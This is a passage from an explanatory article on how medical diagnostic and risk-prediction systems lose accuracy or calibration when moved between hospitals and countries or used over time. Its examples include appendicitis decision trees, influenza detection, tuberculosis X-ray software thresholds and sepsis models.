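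The computer gave its first choice a probability above 95% in 23 of the 26 cases, and was right in 17 of those (74%). Double-counting symptoms and using a short list of diseases would both produce such overconfidence. The accuracy figures are very uncertain because there were so few cases and most of the other cases were missing. Matching the database to the sailors' age could not correct for a diagnosis missing from the list.

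### Programs that learned from the European databases

By the 1990s, researchers had records from several countries on similar forms, so they could build a program from one country's records and test it on another's, then do the reverse. One team trained neural networks to recognise appendicitis using Finnish records, German records, and both together. All the networks classified the Finnish patients with appendicitis well, including the one trained only on German records. The network trained only on Finnish records had trouble with the German patients. The team suspected differences in the patients or in how the hospitals had collected the data, and advised caution in using any system from another centre.

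The spectrum effect could make a transfer work in one direction only. Suppose that few of the Finnish patients had conditions that mimic appendicitis. Almost any sensible rule, including one from Germany, would then separate patients with appendicitis from those without it in Finland. A rule learned in Finland would be based on few examples of the mimics and would fail on them in Germany.

Zorman and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they trained programs on each of their three databases and tested them on the others. The two experiments may share some German records, so the second may not independently confirm the first. One of their methods built decision trees, which classify a patient as having "appendicitis" or "other disease" through a series of questions, with each answer determining the next question.

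The researchers trained the trees on roughly equal numbers of patients with and without appendicitis, so the trees could not learn that appendicitis was more common in central and eastern Europe than in Germany. Among the test patients, the proportions were close to the real ones.

| Tree trained on | Tested on | Correct | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
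| Central and eastern Europe | Central and eastern Europe | 84% | 89% | 80% | 85% |
| Central and eastern Europe | Six German departments | 65% | 86% | 60% | 73% |
| Central and eastern Europe | 14 German centres | 53% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Six German departments | Six German departments | 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Six German departments | Central and eastern Europe | 76% | 66% | 82% | 74% |
| 14 German centres | 14 German centres | 52% | 51% | 53% | 52% |

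The eastern tree seems to have transferred poorly to Germany. It was right 84% of the time in the east, 65% in the six German departments and 53% in the 14 German centres. The tree from the six German departments did slightly better in the east than in those departments. Neural networks trained on the eastern patients also lost accuracy in Germany, from 82% in the east to 60% in the six departments and 50% in the 14 centres.

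Prevalence explains very little of the fall in accuracy. The training was balanced, and if the eastern tree had kept its sensitivity and specificity in the six German departments, the smaller share of patients with appendicitis would have lowered its accuracy only from 84% to 82%. The rest of the fall, to 65%, came almost entirely from patients without appendicitis. The tree wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 20% of these patients in its original setting and in 40% in the six departments.

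Every tree did little better than a coin toss in the 14 centres, including the one trained there. Zorman and colleagues attribute this to the complicated cases referred to these centres. That may be right, but hard cases alone would not easily explain why the tree from the 14 centres did worse than guessing in the east, where it diagnosed appendicitis in 39% of the patients who had it and 48% of those who did not. If general hospitals had kept the typical cases and referred the misleading ones, the usual signs could point the wrong way among the patients they referred. A difference in how the databases coded the answers would have the same effect. A difference in appendicitis between countries is probably not the explanation, since the tree from the six German departments did no better in the 14 centres than the eastern one.

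The share of correct diagnoses is a poor measure for comparing these databases. In the six departments, a program that never diagnosed appendicitis would be correct in about 82% of cases, more often than either tree. The average of sensitivity and specificity is fairer, because such a program would score only 50%. On that measure, the eastern tree scored 73% in the six departments, and the tree trained in those departments scored 74%.

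So most of the eastern tree's fall in performance came from moving to patients who were harder for any tree to classify. Their diseases may have resembled appendicitis more closely. The final diagnoses may also have contributed. The eastern ones were the diagnoses at discharge, unlike those in the six departments. Doctors made these diagnoses after seeing the same signs the tree used, which makes them easier to predict from those signs.

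A surgeon in one of the six departments would still have noticed a difference between the two trees. Among the 414 test patients, the eastern tree found 64 of the 74 cases of appendicitis and raised 136 false alarms, while the local tree found 55 and raised 90. Which tree is better depends on how many needless operations or nights under observation are acceptable to prevent one burst appendix.

The number of training patients also did not determine how accurate a tree was in a new place. A second tree from the six departments, trained on 422 patients, was correct 82% of the time in central and eastern Europe, compared with 84% for the tree built there from 2,186 local patients.

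## Do machine-learning systems transfer between hospitals and countries?

Researchers designed the Leeds form so that every doctor would record the same things in the same way. Most recent systems learn instead from electronic notes and digital images that hospitals produce for their own purposes. A new hospital may treat the same diseases in the same kinds of patients but write its notes or take its X-rays differently. The 1981 argument was about diseases and their symptoms, so a loss of accuracy at a new hospital supports it only if differences in the patients cause at least part of that loss.

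In *A study of the transferability of influenza case detection systems* (2017), Ye, Wagner and colleagues tried to separate these causes. Teams at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and at Intermountain Healthcare in Utah each built a system to detect influenza from emergency department notes. In each system, a parser searched the notes for 79 findings, such as cough or fever, and a Bayesian network turned those findings into probabilities. A Bayesian network applies Bayes' theorem, as the Leeds program did, but can allow for links between findings. The researchers did not let the two parser teams communicate or see each other's notes.

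Each network learned from more than 40,000 visits between 2008 and 2010. The researchers then tested both systems on a year of visits to both organisations. Patients had laboratory-confirmed influenza in 1,000 of these 421,108 visits.

| AUC | Pittsburgh system at home | Pittsburgh system in Utah | Utah system at home | Utah system in Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza against all other patients | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
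| Influenza against patients who tested negative for it | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The Pittsburgh system lost little performance when moved, but the Utah system lost more, mainly because of the parsers. The Utah parser had separate rules for each section of a note, and Pittsburgh's notes probably had different section names. It detected only 53% of the findings in Pittsburgh's notes. When the researchers gave the Utah network the Pittsburgh parser's findings instead, its AUC in Pittsburgh rose from 0.87 to 0.91, closing half of the gap to the local system.

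Differences between the patients could explain the other half, but so could a mismatch between parser and network. For example, the Utah network used the patient's highest temperature, which the Pittsburgh parser never extracted. Ye and colleagues also compared every combination of hospital, parser and network. Networks trained on local patients had an average AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for transferred ones. They attribute this gap to differences between the populations, though differences in how doctors write notes would have a similar effect.

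Retraining the Utah network on Pittsburgh patients while keeping the Utah parser made it slightly worse (0.84). Training on local patients did not help while the parser was missing so many of their findings.

The Pittsburgh system's AUC of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks. Both systems' networks used mentions of a nasal swab and of a positive influenza test. Since only patients with a positive test counted as having influenza, these mentions distinguished them from the other patients, most of whom had not been tested. Such mentions would be useful in almost any hospital, however influenza presented there. The comparison with patients who tested negative is stricter, and in that comparison the system's AUC in Utah was only 0.75, though this was still close to its AUC in Pittsburgh.

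The delay before notes reached the electronic record had a larger effect than the move from Pittsburgh to Utah. When the Pittsburgh system was run on the day the patient arrived, its AUC was 0.80 in Pittsburgh and 0.65 in Utah. A day later, it was 0.90 in Pittsburgh and 0.92 in Utah. On the first day, 38% of Utah patients had a note in the electronic record, compared with 60% in Pittsburgh, but by the second day the share was higher in Utah. The transfer would therefore have worked for a health department counting the previous day's cases, but not for a doctor who needed help with a patient who had just arrived.

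### Childhood appendicitis in Regensburg and Düsseldorf

*External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* (Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent test, again on appendicitis, in two German hospitals. The models were trained on 430 children and adolescents admitted to a children's hospital in Regensburg with suspected appendicitis, then tested on 301 patients from a general hospital in Düsseldorf. They used 38 items from the history, examination, blood and urine tests, and ultrasound.

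The best model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.85 for appendicitis, and from 0.90 to 0.75 for complicated appendicitis, meaning an abscess or a burst appendix. The model's lead over random guessing in diagnosing appendicitis also shrank a great deal on another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. The model's score on this measure hardly changed, but random guessing would have scored 0.43 in Regensburg and 0.76 in Düsseldorf.

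Appendicitis was more common in Düsseldorf, at 76.2% of patients compared with 57.2%. This difference would make the predicted probabilities too low, and the original cut-off of 0.5 did work less well there. But a change in prevalence alone does not affect the AUC, so something else must have lowered it.

Differences in referral are a plausible explanation. Family doctors and paediatricians in Düsseldorf tended to send children to the surgeons once appendicitis was already fairly clear, whereas the Regensburg hospital often admitted children with a tender abdomen and no clear diagnosis for observation. The Düsseldorf children who turned out not to have appendicitis had therefore probably looked as if they did, which makes it harder for any model to distinguish them from those who had it. The Düsseldorf patients were also younger, because general surgeons there treated anyone aged 14 or over.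 Some of them fell ill during the COVID-19 pandemic, when families may have waited longer before going to hospital. All of these differences could arise even if appendicitis took the same course in both cities.

The ultrasound records from Regensburg and Düsseldorf differed too much for the patients to be the only cause. Among patients whose records said whether the lymph nodes looked abnormal, 68.5% had abnormal nodes in Regensburg and 2.7% in Düsseldorf. Regensburg left more of these items blank, so doctors there may have mentioned many signs mainly when they saw them. The researchers filled each blank with a value based on the five most similar patients, so if most of the recorded values were positive, many of the filled-in ones would be too. The width of the appendix and whether the doctor could see it were among the model's three most important items, so the model depended heavily on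 the ultrasound record, which was the part that differed most.

Some of the 0.96 in Regensburg may also come from the way the researchers defined the disease. If a child had no operation, and so no pathologist examined the appendix, they counted the child as having appendicitis if the appendix was at least 6 mm wide and the child had at least four points on the Alvarado score or a similar score for children. The model's inputs included the width and both scores, so it could learn this rule instead of learning to recognise the disease. Surgeons in Regensburg operated on 38.4% of the patients, but 57.2% counted as having appendicitis, so at least a third of the positive labels came from the rule. In Düsseldorf, where surgeons operated on 80.5%, at most about a quarter did. The test in Düsseldorf was therefore harder, and the move itself probably reduced the model's performance by less than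 the 11 points observed.

Adding 80% of the Düsseldorf patients to the training data raised the AUC only from 0.85 to 0.87. Marcinkevičs and colleagues take this as a sign that retraining has limits. But about 60 patients remained for testing, perhaps 14 of them without appendicitis, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain.

### Systems that learn the hospital

An image-reading network can detect unrecorded differences between hospitals. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The networks could also identify an X-ray's source with more than 99.9% accuracy, using features such as the metal markers that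 technicians place beside the patient.

Prevalence differed so much between the two hospitals that ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of about 0.86 on the combined images. The network trained on both sets reached 0.93 on new images from the same hospitals, but only about 0.82 on images from Indiana University, where clues about which hospital an image came from were useless.

The network could have failed in Indiana even if pneumonia looked the same there, because it had used a difference in prevalence between its two original hospitals as a shortcut. Pooling cases from several hospitals may therefore not solve the transfer problem, as the OMGE researchers hoped it would. The Leeds program could not use this shortcut because its form did not record the hospital. Researchers now call the problem shortcut learning and often test for it. In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found it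 in networks meant to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays.

A test of a sepsis model in the same year drew more public attention, though it is less informative about causes. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, had sold many hospitals a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63 when they tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the score the hospital used for alerts, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all stays.

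Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently, so part of that gap may not be a failure of transfer. The study was still a serious warning to hospitals that had relied on Epic's figures. In 2022 Epic released a revised version of its model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

### Tuberculosis X-rays across countries

The largest tests across countries involve software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It gives each image a score, usually from 0 to 100 or 0 to 1, and patients whose score is above a chosen threshold give a sputum sample for a laboratory test. WHO's target for this first step is a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 70%.

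*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 products on X-rays from 774 people in a national survey in South Africa, 258 of whom had confirmed tuberculosis. A South Korean company's product had the highest AUC, 0.90. One South African company's product came a close second and another's came last. Software from abroad could therefore rank South African patients well, although a company's location does not show where its training images came from.

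The thresholds did not transfer well between countries. In an earlier study in Bangladesh, the Dutch product CAD4TB detected 90% of people with tuberculosis at a threshold of 50 out of 100. Qin and colleagues calculate that the same version at the same threshold would have detected 64% in the South African survey. Reaching 90% there required a threshold of 3, at which specificity was only 56%.

People with tuberculosis must have scored lower in South Africa, because the threshold that finds 90% of cases depends only on their scores, not on how common the disease is. One likely reason is that their disease was at an earlier stage. The Bangladeshi patients had gone to a clinic for help, whereas the South African survey teams went looking for cases, and 57% of the people they found with tuberculosis had no symptoms. Screening tends to find earlier disease, which WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence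 and rationale* gives as a reason to judge the software separately for the two uses. The X-ray machines may also have differed.

#### Past tuberculosis, HIV and the machine

In *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues (2025) looked for the threshold that each group of patients would need. They used X-rays from 6,524 people in South Africa and Lesotho, 288 of whom had tuberculosis.

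| Group | AUC | Threshold for 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| No previous tuberculosis | 0.89 | 16 |
| Previous tuberculosis | 0.76 | 38 |
| HIV-negative | 0.86 | 9 |
| HIV-positive | 0.87 | 29 |
| X-ray machine with the lowest threshold | 0.83 | 7 |
| X-ray machine with the highest threshold | 0.83 | 39 |

These figures are for version 7 of the software. Across all the patients it needed a threshold of 21, while version 6 needed 52 on the same X-rays.

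Past tuberculosis has the clearest effect. It leaves scars that can look like active disease, so people who have recovered get high scores. When Qin and colleagues set another product, qXR, to a threshold of 0.5, its specificity was 87% in people who had never had tuberculosis and 37% in people who had. If one in a hundred people without active disease had previously had tuberculosis, the overall specificity would be about 87%. If one in five had, as in the South African sample, it would be about 77%. A better scanner would not remove this difference. It is the kind the 1981 argument was about, where a finding is more common in some places than in others among people *without* the disease.

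Nzimande and colleagues found that patients with HIV needed a higher threshold, which is harder to explain. Doctors expect HIV to make tuberculosis less visible on an X-ray, because a weakened immune system does less damage to the lungs while fighting the infection, and that should call for a lower threshold. The way participants entered the study may explain the result. Some had gone to a health facility with symptoms and needed a threshold of 27, while others came from a household survey and needed a threshold of 16. If more of the patients with HIV came from facilities, their disease may have been more advanced.

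The effect of HIV was in the expected direction at a clinic in Maputo, Mozambique, for people with advanced HIV disease. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* reports that, at the national threshold of 0.5, the software detected only 58 of 116 patients with tuberculosis. Some of the 116 were diagnosed by a doctor without laboratory confirmation, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Qin and colleagues found that the products generally had lower AUCs in people with HIV, but no difference was statistically significant. A programme therefore can't apply a standard correction for HIV. It would need to know how advanced its patients' HIV is and how they came to be at the clinic.

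The threshold needed to find 90% of people with tuberculosis varied widely between X-ray machines, from 7 to 39, although the AUC was the same on the machines with the lowest and highest thresholds. The machine with the highest threshold was used on only 17 people with tuberculosis. The software can miss only one of them and still find 90%, so the threshold depends almost entirely on the two patients with the faintest signs. The choice of machine may well matter, but this study is too small to show how much.

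It also can't explain why the AUC was 0.91 in South Africa but 0.86 in Lesotho. Nzimande and colleagues point out that all the South Africans had their X-rays on a model of machine that nobody in Lesotho used. The South Africans had also all gone to a health facility with symptoms, while most of the people from Lesotho came from the household survey. Because the country, the machine and the route into the study changed together, no analysis of these patients can separate their effects.

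#### Where prevalence does move the threshold

Prevalence matters once a programme has to consider the cost of laboratory tests. WHO puts the prevalence of tuberculosis at under 5% where teams screen the public and at 10–20% among patients who go to a clinic with symptoms or other signs of risk. If 2% of 1,000 people had tuberculosis, software that exactly met the target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity would flag 312 of them. Only 18 of those would have the disease, so the laboratory would run about 17 tests for each case found. If 15% had tuberculosis, the software would flag 390 people, of whom 135 would have the disease, or about three tests per case. A programme that could afford only ten tests per case would have to raise the software's threshold for flagging people at 2% prevalence and could lower it at 15%.

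Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people in Uganda with qXR and asked those who scored above the threshold, 0.1 for most of the study, for a sputum sample. Tuberculosis was four times as common in men as in women. A man with a score of 0.52 had about a 2% chance of a positive sputum test, as did a woman with a score of 0.81. Tuberculosis was about equally common in people over and under 40, but 26% of the older group scored at least 0.1, compared with 9% of the younger group, probably because the older people had more old scars and other lung conditions.

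Yet using separate thresholds for each age and sex raised the sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. Most people with confirmed tuberculosis (272 of 382) scored 0.9 or more, which was above all the thresholds, so moving the threshold in the middle of the scale changed the outcome for only a few. The choice of threshold would matter more in the South African survey, where many more of the cases had low scores.

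The Ugandan figures also depend on how many untested people had tuberculosis. Sung and colleagues assumed a rate of 0.1% among those who scored below 0.1, based on another Ugandan study. If the true rate were 0.3%, the sensitivity at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 would be 66% instead of 79%. More than 80% of the participants scored below 0.1, so even a very low rate of disease among them means many missed cases. Two countries could therefore report different sensitivities for the same software because researchers in one searched more thoroughly for cases the software had missed.

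### Setting the threshold locally

WHO has recommended this kind of software for people aged 15 and over since 2021, initially based on evidence from three products. It approved six products in June 2025, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a notice republished by the European patient group EATG. Public and non-profit buyers in 138 low- and middle-income countries can now buy two of the six, CAD4TB and the Indian product Genki, under agreements that the Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026) announced in July 2026.

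WHO found that the accuracy of the same software at the same threshold varied substantially between settings. Approval does not specify a threshold, and WHO calls it "essential to calibrate the threshold" for each product, setting and population. After calibration, WHO advises programmes to keep comparing the software's results with those of human readers and laboratory tests, and to track how many people it refers.

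Following this advice takes more than changing a setting. The Stop TB Partnership, an international body that supports tuberculosis programmes, lists four strategies, from "set and forget" to a full research study, and notes that only the manufacturer can change the threshold in the software. The full study, which follows a toolkit that WHO helped to publish, gives the best answer, but Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026) warn in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* that some programmes lack the time, money or staff for it.

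The charity Médecins Sans Frontières used a cheaper method to choose a threshold for CAD4TB in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. Before the software arrived, radiologists had examined 641 X-rays and referred 35% of the people for a sputum test. The team ran the same X-rays through the software and found that a threshold of 27 would refer the same share. They started at 25 to miss fewer cases. On a day when the team screened 87 people, the laboratory could test about 30 of them, or 35%. After two weeks the software was referring 37.5%, so they raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later they raised it to 32, and referrals fell to about a quarter of the people screened.

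This fitted the software to the local laboratory and to the habits of the local radiologists, which is useful in a programme where a late result may never reach the patient. It did not measure how many cases the software missed. The team found tuberculosis in 4.9% of the people they screened at a threshold of 28, and in 4.2% at a threshold of 32. The higher threshold may have missed some cases, or the team may have moved to neighbourhoods with less tuberculosis. The figures cannot show which, because people with low scores and no symptoms did not give sputum.

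## What does the passage of time do to a diagnostic system?

Even in the hospital where a diagnostic system was first used, diseases become rarer or more common over the years, new ones appear, and doctors change the tests they order. The 1981 argument was about differences between places, but its four steps apply equally well to two periods in the same hospital. If prevalence or presentation has changed since the hospital collected the training cases, good results from that time are not enough to show that the system still works.

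### Seasons, outbreaks, trends and habits

Some changes repeat every year. *Seasonal variations of acute appendicitis and nonspecific abdominal pain in Finland* (Ilves, Fagerström and colleagues, 2014) examined national hospital records from 1987 to 2007 and found that appendicitis was more common in the warm months, while non-specific pain was not. The Leeds program's priors were fixed, so they could not reflect seasonal changes. Because these changes are predictable, a program could use a different prior for each month.

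A busy season doesn't always change the prior probabilities. The emergency department at Perth Children's Hospital in Australia saw an average of 214 patients a day in August and 161 in January, but about a fifth of the children needed a hospital bed in both the winter and the summer quarters (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*).

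An outbreak can introduce a disease that is missing from every diagnostic system built before it. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, studied 431,017 admissions to five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. Sepsis caused by COVID-19, which did not exist before the pandemic, occurred in 1.5% of admissions, compared with 7.1% for presumed bacterial sepsis. Mortality among patients with COVID-19 sepsis fell from 33.4% in the first quarter of the study to 14.9% in the last, so a system trained on the first months of the outbreak would soon have been out of date too.

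Slow trends are easier to miss. Ilves, Paajanen and colleagues (2011) found in *Changing Incidence of Acute Appendicitis and Nonspecific Abdominal Pain* that the incidence of appendicitis in Finland fell by 32% between 1987 and 2007. Non-specific pain also became less common, so the fall in appendicitis alone does not show how the balance between the two changed. The change is clearer in records from a single Finnish emergency department, where Paajanen, Fagerström and colleagues found that appendicitis accounted for 23% of acute abdominal pain in 1986 and 11% in 2012, while non-specific pain stayed between 31% and 37%.

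Findings with a likelihood ratio of 3 would give a patient a 47% chance of appendicitis in 1986 and a 27% chance in 2012, because the odds of appendicitis in that department fell by a factor of 2.4. The difference between the six German departments and central and eastern Europe was 3.4-fold, so the change over 26 years in one department was of the same order as the difference between these places.

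Trends also differ between countries. In Spain, hospital admissions for appendicitis rose by 0.6% a year from 1998 to 2009 and then fell by about 1% a year (*Hospitalization Trends for Acute Appendicitis in Spain, 1998 to 2017*). Correcting a Spanish program for the Finnish decline would have made it worse until 2009.

Part of the decline may come from better diagnosis. Doctors in the Finnish emergency department used CT scans for 2% of patients with abdominal pain at the start of the period and 37% at the end. A scan can rule out appendicitis in a patient who would once have had surgery. *National Trends in Hospitalizations for Appendectomy in Children, 2001-2017* suggests better imaging as one reason appendix operations on American children fell from 11.2 to 6.4 per 10,000 a year.

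Changes in medical practice can also affect a system even when the patients stay the same. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built a model to predict deaths among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for blood clots). The model's AUC fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease. When two other hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive version, the researchers detected no shift in the data.

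A new test mattered less than a change in doctors' habits because those habits affect what it means for a test to have been ordered. If doctors order a D-dimer test only when they suspect a clot, the existence of a result indicates that suspicion. Once they order the test by a different rule, it no longer does so as reliably.

### Losing the sense of smell

COVID-19 also provides an unusually clear example of a change in presentation. *Symptom prevalence, duration, and risk of hospital admission* (Menni, Valdes and colleagues, 2022) used reports from a British symptom app to compare people infected while the Delta variant was dominant with people infected while Omicron was. The two periods were less than four weeks apart, and the study matched 4,990 people from each by age, sex and number of vaccine doses. In the Delta group, 52.7% lost their sense of smell, compared with 16.7% in the Omicron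 group.

Suppose someone had built a diagnostic program using data from Delta patients. Menni and colleagues studied only infected people, so the example uses two invented figures: 20% of the people who consult the program have COVID-19, and 5% of the others have lost their sense of smell.

| For 1,000 people | Delta | Omicron |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, smell lost | 105 | 33 |
| Not infected, smell lost | 40 | 40 |
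| Likelihood ratio of losing smell | 10.5 | 3.3 |
| Probability of COVID-19 if smell lost | 72% | 46% |
| Probability of COVID-19 if smell not lost | 11% | 18% |

Under Omicron the program would still print 72% and 11%, too high for people who have lost their sense of smell and too low for everyone else. These probabilities depend on the invented figures, but the program would overstate the likelihood ratio for loss of smell by a factor of about 3.2 (52.7/16.7) whatever share of uninfected people cannot smell, as long as that share stays the same.

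A rise in prevalence could hide part of this error. If the share of people with COVID-19 doubled to 40% at the same time, the correct probability for someone who had lost their sense of smell would be 69%, close to the program's 72%. For someone who had not, the correct probability would be 37%, but the program would still give 11%. Checking only patients with loss of smell, the best-known symptom, would therefore miss the error.

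All of the app's users had symptoms and at least two vaccine doses, and they reported their own test results, so they were not typical patients. If losing their sense of smell prompted people to take a test, both percentages are too high. The two periods also differed in how recently people had been vaccinated, so the virus may not be the only cause of the change.

But studies elsewhere found nearly the same thing, so how often people lost their sense of taste or smell depended far more on the date than on the country. In Germany, 54.5% of people with symptoms had this loss during the Delta period and 18.3% during the Omicron period (*COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Digital Pandemic Surveillance in Germany (eCOV Study)*). In North Carolina, the figure was 55% before Delta and 17% during the Omicron period (*COVID-19 Symptoms by Variant Period*).

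### How models age

The longest of these studies, *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), followed seven models for nine years. Researchers trained the models on patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003, to predict which patients would develop kidney injury in hospital, and then tested them on each later year. All seven kept their discrimination, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. This gradual loss of calibration is called *calibration drift*.

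The main cause seems to have been a change in how common kidney injury was. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis that covers the same models and others that predict death, reports that overprediction grew as both outcomes became rarer, as expected from a prevalence shift. Overprediction of kidney injury grew in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

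Calibration can also worsen within months. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in daily use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed them. The *calibration slope* in the table should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, so high predicted risks tend to be too high and low ones too low.

| System | Measure | Before use | Months 0–5 | Month 6 onward |
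|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | AUC | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| | Calibration slope | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | AUC | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| | Calibration slope | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | AUC | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| | Calibration slope | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | AUC | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| | Calibration slope | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

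In the ward and sepsis systems, calibration had clearly worsened within six months, while the AUC had barely changed. The system that read scans was an exception, with the largest fall in AUC of the four. The AUC held up best in the only system that made diagnoses, but one system is too few to show that diagnostic systems deteriorate more slowly than predictive ones.

Prevalence cannot explain much of this, because the share of the ward system's patients who needed intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, and the other outcomes were about as steady. Kopanitsa found that calibration was worse in periods when more of the system's inputs were missing or late, for example because a laboratory result was still pending. Changes in the patients' age and other characteristics had a much weaker association with calibration. These are correlations from a single organisation, but like the Toronto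 result, they suggest that the hospital's routines matter as well as its patients.

Williams and colleagues found a larger decline at Perth Children's Hospital. They trained a model on a year of records to predict which children in the emergency department would need a bed, then ran it unchanged on the next five years. Its AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. They also forecast the number of beds needed each day by adding up the predicted probabilities. The average error of this forecast rose from 2.7 beds to 10.6, at a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day.

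The share of children admitted had risen by only a little over one percentage point, which alone would leave the forecast two or three beds short. Most of the error must therefore have come from a change in the relationship between the inputs and admission, and the fall in AUC supports this. The decline became much faster from early 2022, when COVID-19 spread widely in Western Australia, so a model's age in years is a poor guide to how well it still performs.

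The researchers compared different intervals between retrainings to see how soon a model becomes less accurate. Monthly retraining worked about as well as weekly. Retraining every two months produced significantly worse forecasts, but the difference was only 0.3 beds a day.

Some models have lasted much better. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports a test on Hong Kong patients from 2018. A model trained on patients from 2008 had an AUC of 0.852, and one trained on patients from 2017 had 0.878, so nine more years of age lowered the AUC by less than 0.03. The comparison did not cover calibration.

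Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, examined calibration at two German hospitals. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury, while the AUCs did not change significantly. The shifts were too small to make the models less useful for decisions, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic. The team included staff of Dedalus, which sells hospital software and so had an interest in the result. The team had also removed some inputs that depended on doctors' habits, such as tests that only high-risk patients receive, which may be one reason the models' performance changed so little.

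By contrast, the Epic sepsis model, which had done poorly in Michigan's external test, flagged a larger share of patients when the pandemic began. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

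Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the number of patients fell by 35% and those who remained were sicker on average. If only patients without alerts had left, the share of patients with alerts would have risen to 14%. The rest of the increase came from a rise in alerts from 953 to 1,363 a day. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and many of the new alerts may have been for patients who were in danger. But the staff's response to a sepsis alert was designed for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment.

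### When a system changes its own test

Once doctors act on a system's output, the records no longer show what would have happened without it. Suppose a system estimates a 30% risk of kidney injury for each of 100 patients. Their doctors stop harmful drugs and prevent half of the 30 expected cases. Only 15 patients develop the injury, so the system appears to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. If someone then adjusts its output to 15%, the doctors may stop intervening, and 30 of the next 100 patients will develop the injury.

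*Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a model that helps diagnose chest pain, warns that using the model changes both the case mix and the link between findings and outcomes. Systems in daily use have this problem, but the kidney models from 2003 did not, because researchers ran them on old records.

Feedback can make a diagnostic system look better than it is. The system can influence who gets a scan, and so which diagnosis is recorded, although treatment cannot change the disease a patient arrived with. If the system classifies a patient's pain as harmless and the doctor sends the patient home, the recorded diagnosis may be "non-specific pain" even if the patient had mild appendicitis that cleared up or was later operated on at another hospital. The system's mistake then counts as a success, and retraining on such records would teach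 it to repeat the mistake.

De Dombal's group avoided feedback in 1971 by hiding the printout from the clinical team. A hospital could still do this for a random sample of patients, but those patients would go without whatever help the system provides.

Outcomes are also known only after a delay. For the systems that Kopanitsa studied, staff knew within three days whether a patient had needed intensive care, but a confirmed diagnosis in the outpatient clinics took two to eight weeks. Omicron became dominant in the UK less than four weeks after WHO named it a variant of concern. With an eight-week delay, a hospital would have had almost no confirmed diagnoses from the Omicron period by the time the variant became dominant.

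A hospital needs enough patients to tell a real change in its system's accuracy from luck. Suppose it sees 30 patients a month to whom the system gives a 70% chance of disease, and the true chance falls to 60%. The hospital would expect 21 cases a month and get about 18, a difference that luck could easily explain. It would need about 170 such patients, or nearly six months of data, for a good chance of detecting the fall.

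### Alarms, true and false

One way to monitor outcomes is a *cumulative-sum* (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small pieces of evidence until they are too strong to ignore. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) adapts this method to calibration. The user first chooses a size of error worth detecting. In the simplest form of the chart, each patient then changes a running total:

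new total = max(0, old total + ln(A/B))

A is the probability of the patient's outcome if the system has drifted by the chosen amount, and B is its probability if the system is still calibrated. Suppose the system predicts 20% and the user wants to detect a doubling of the odds, which would make the true probability 33%. Each patient with the disease adds 0.51 to the total, and each patient without it subtracts 0.18. If 20% is still correct, the total tends to fall back towards zero. If the true probability is 33%, the total rises by about 0.05 per patient on average and would reach an alarm limit of 3 after roughly 60 patients.

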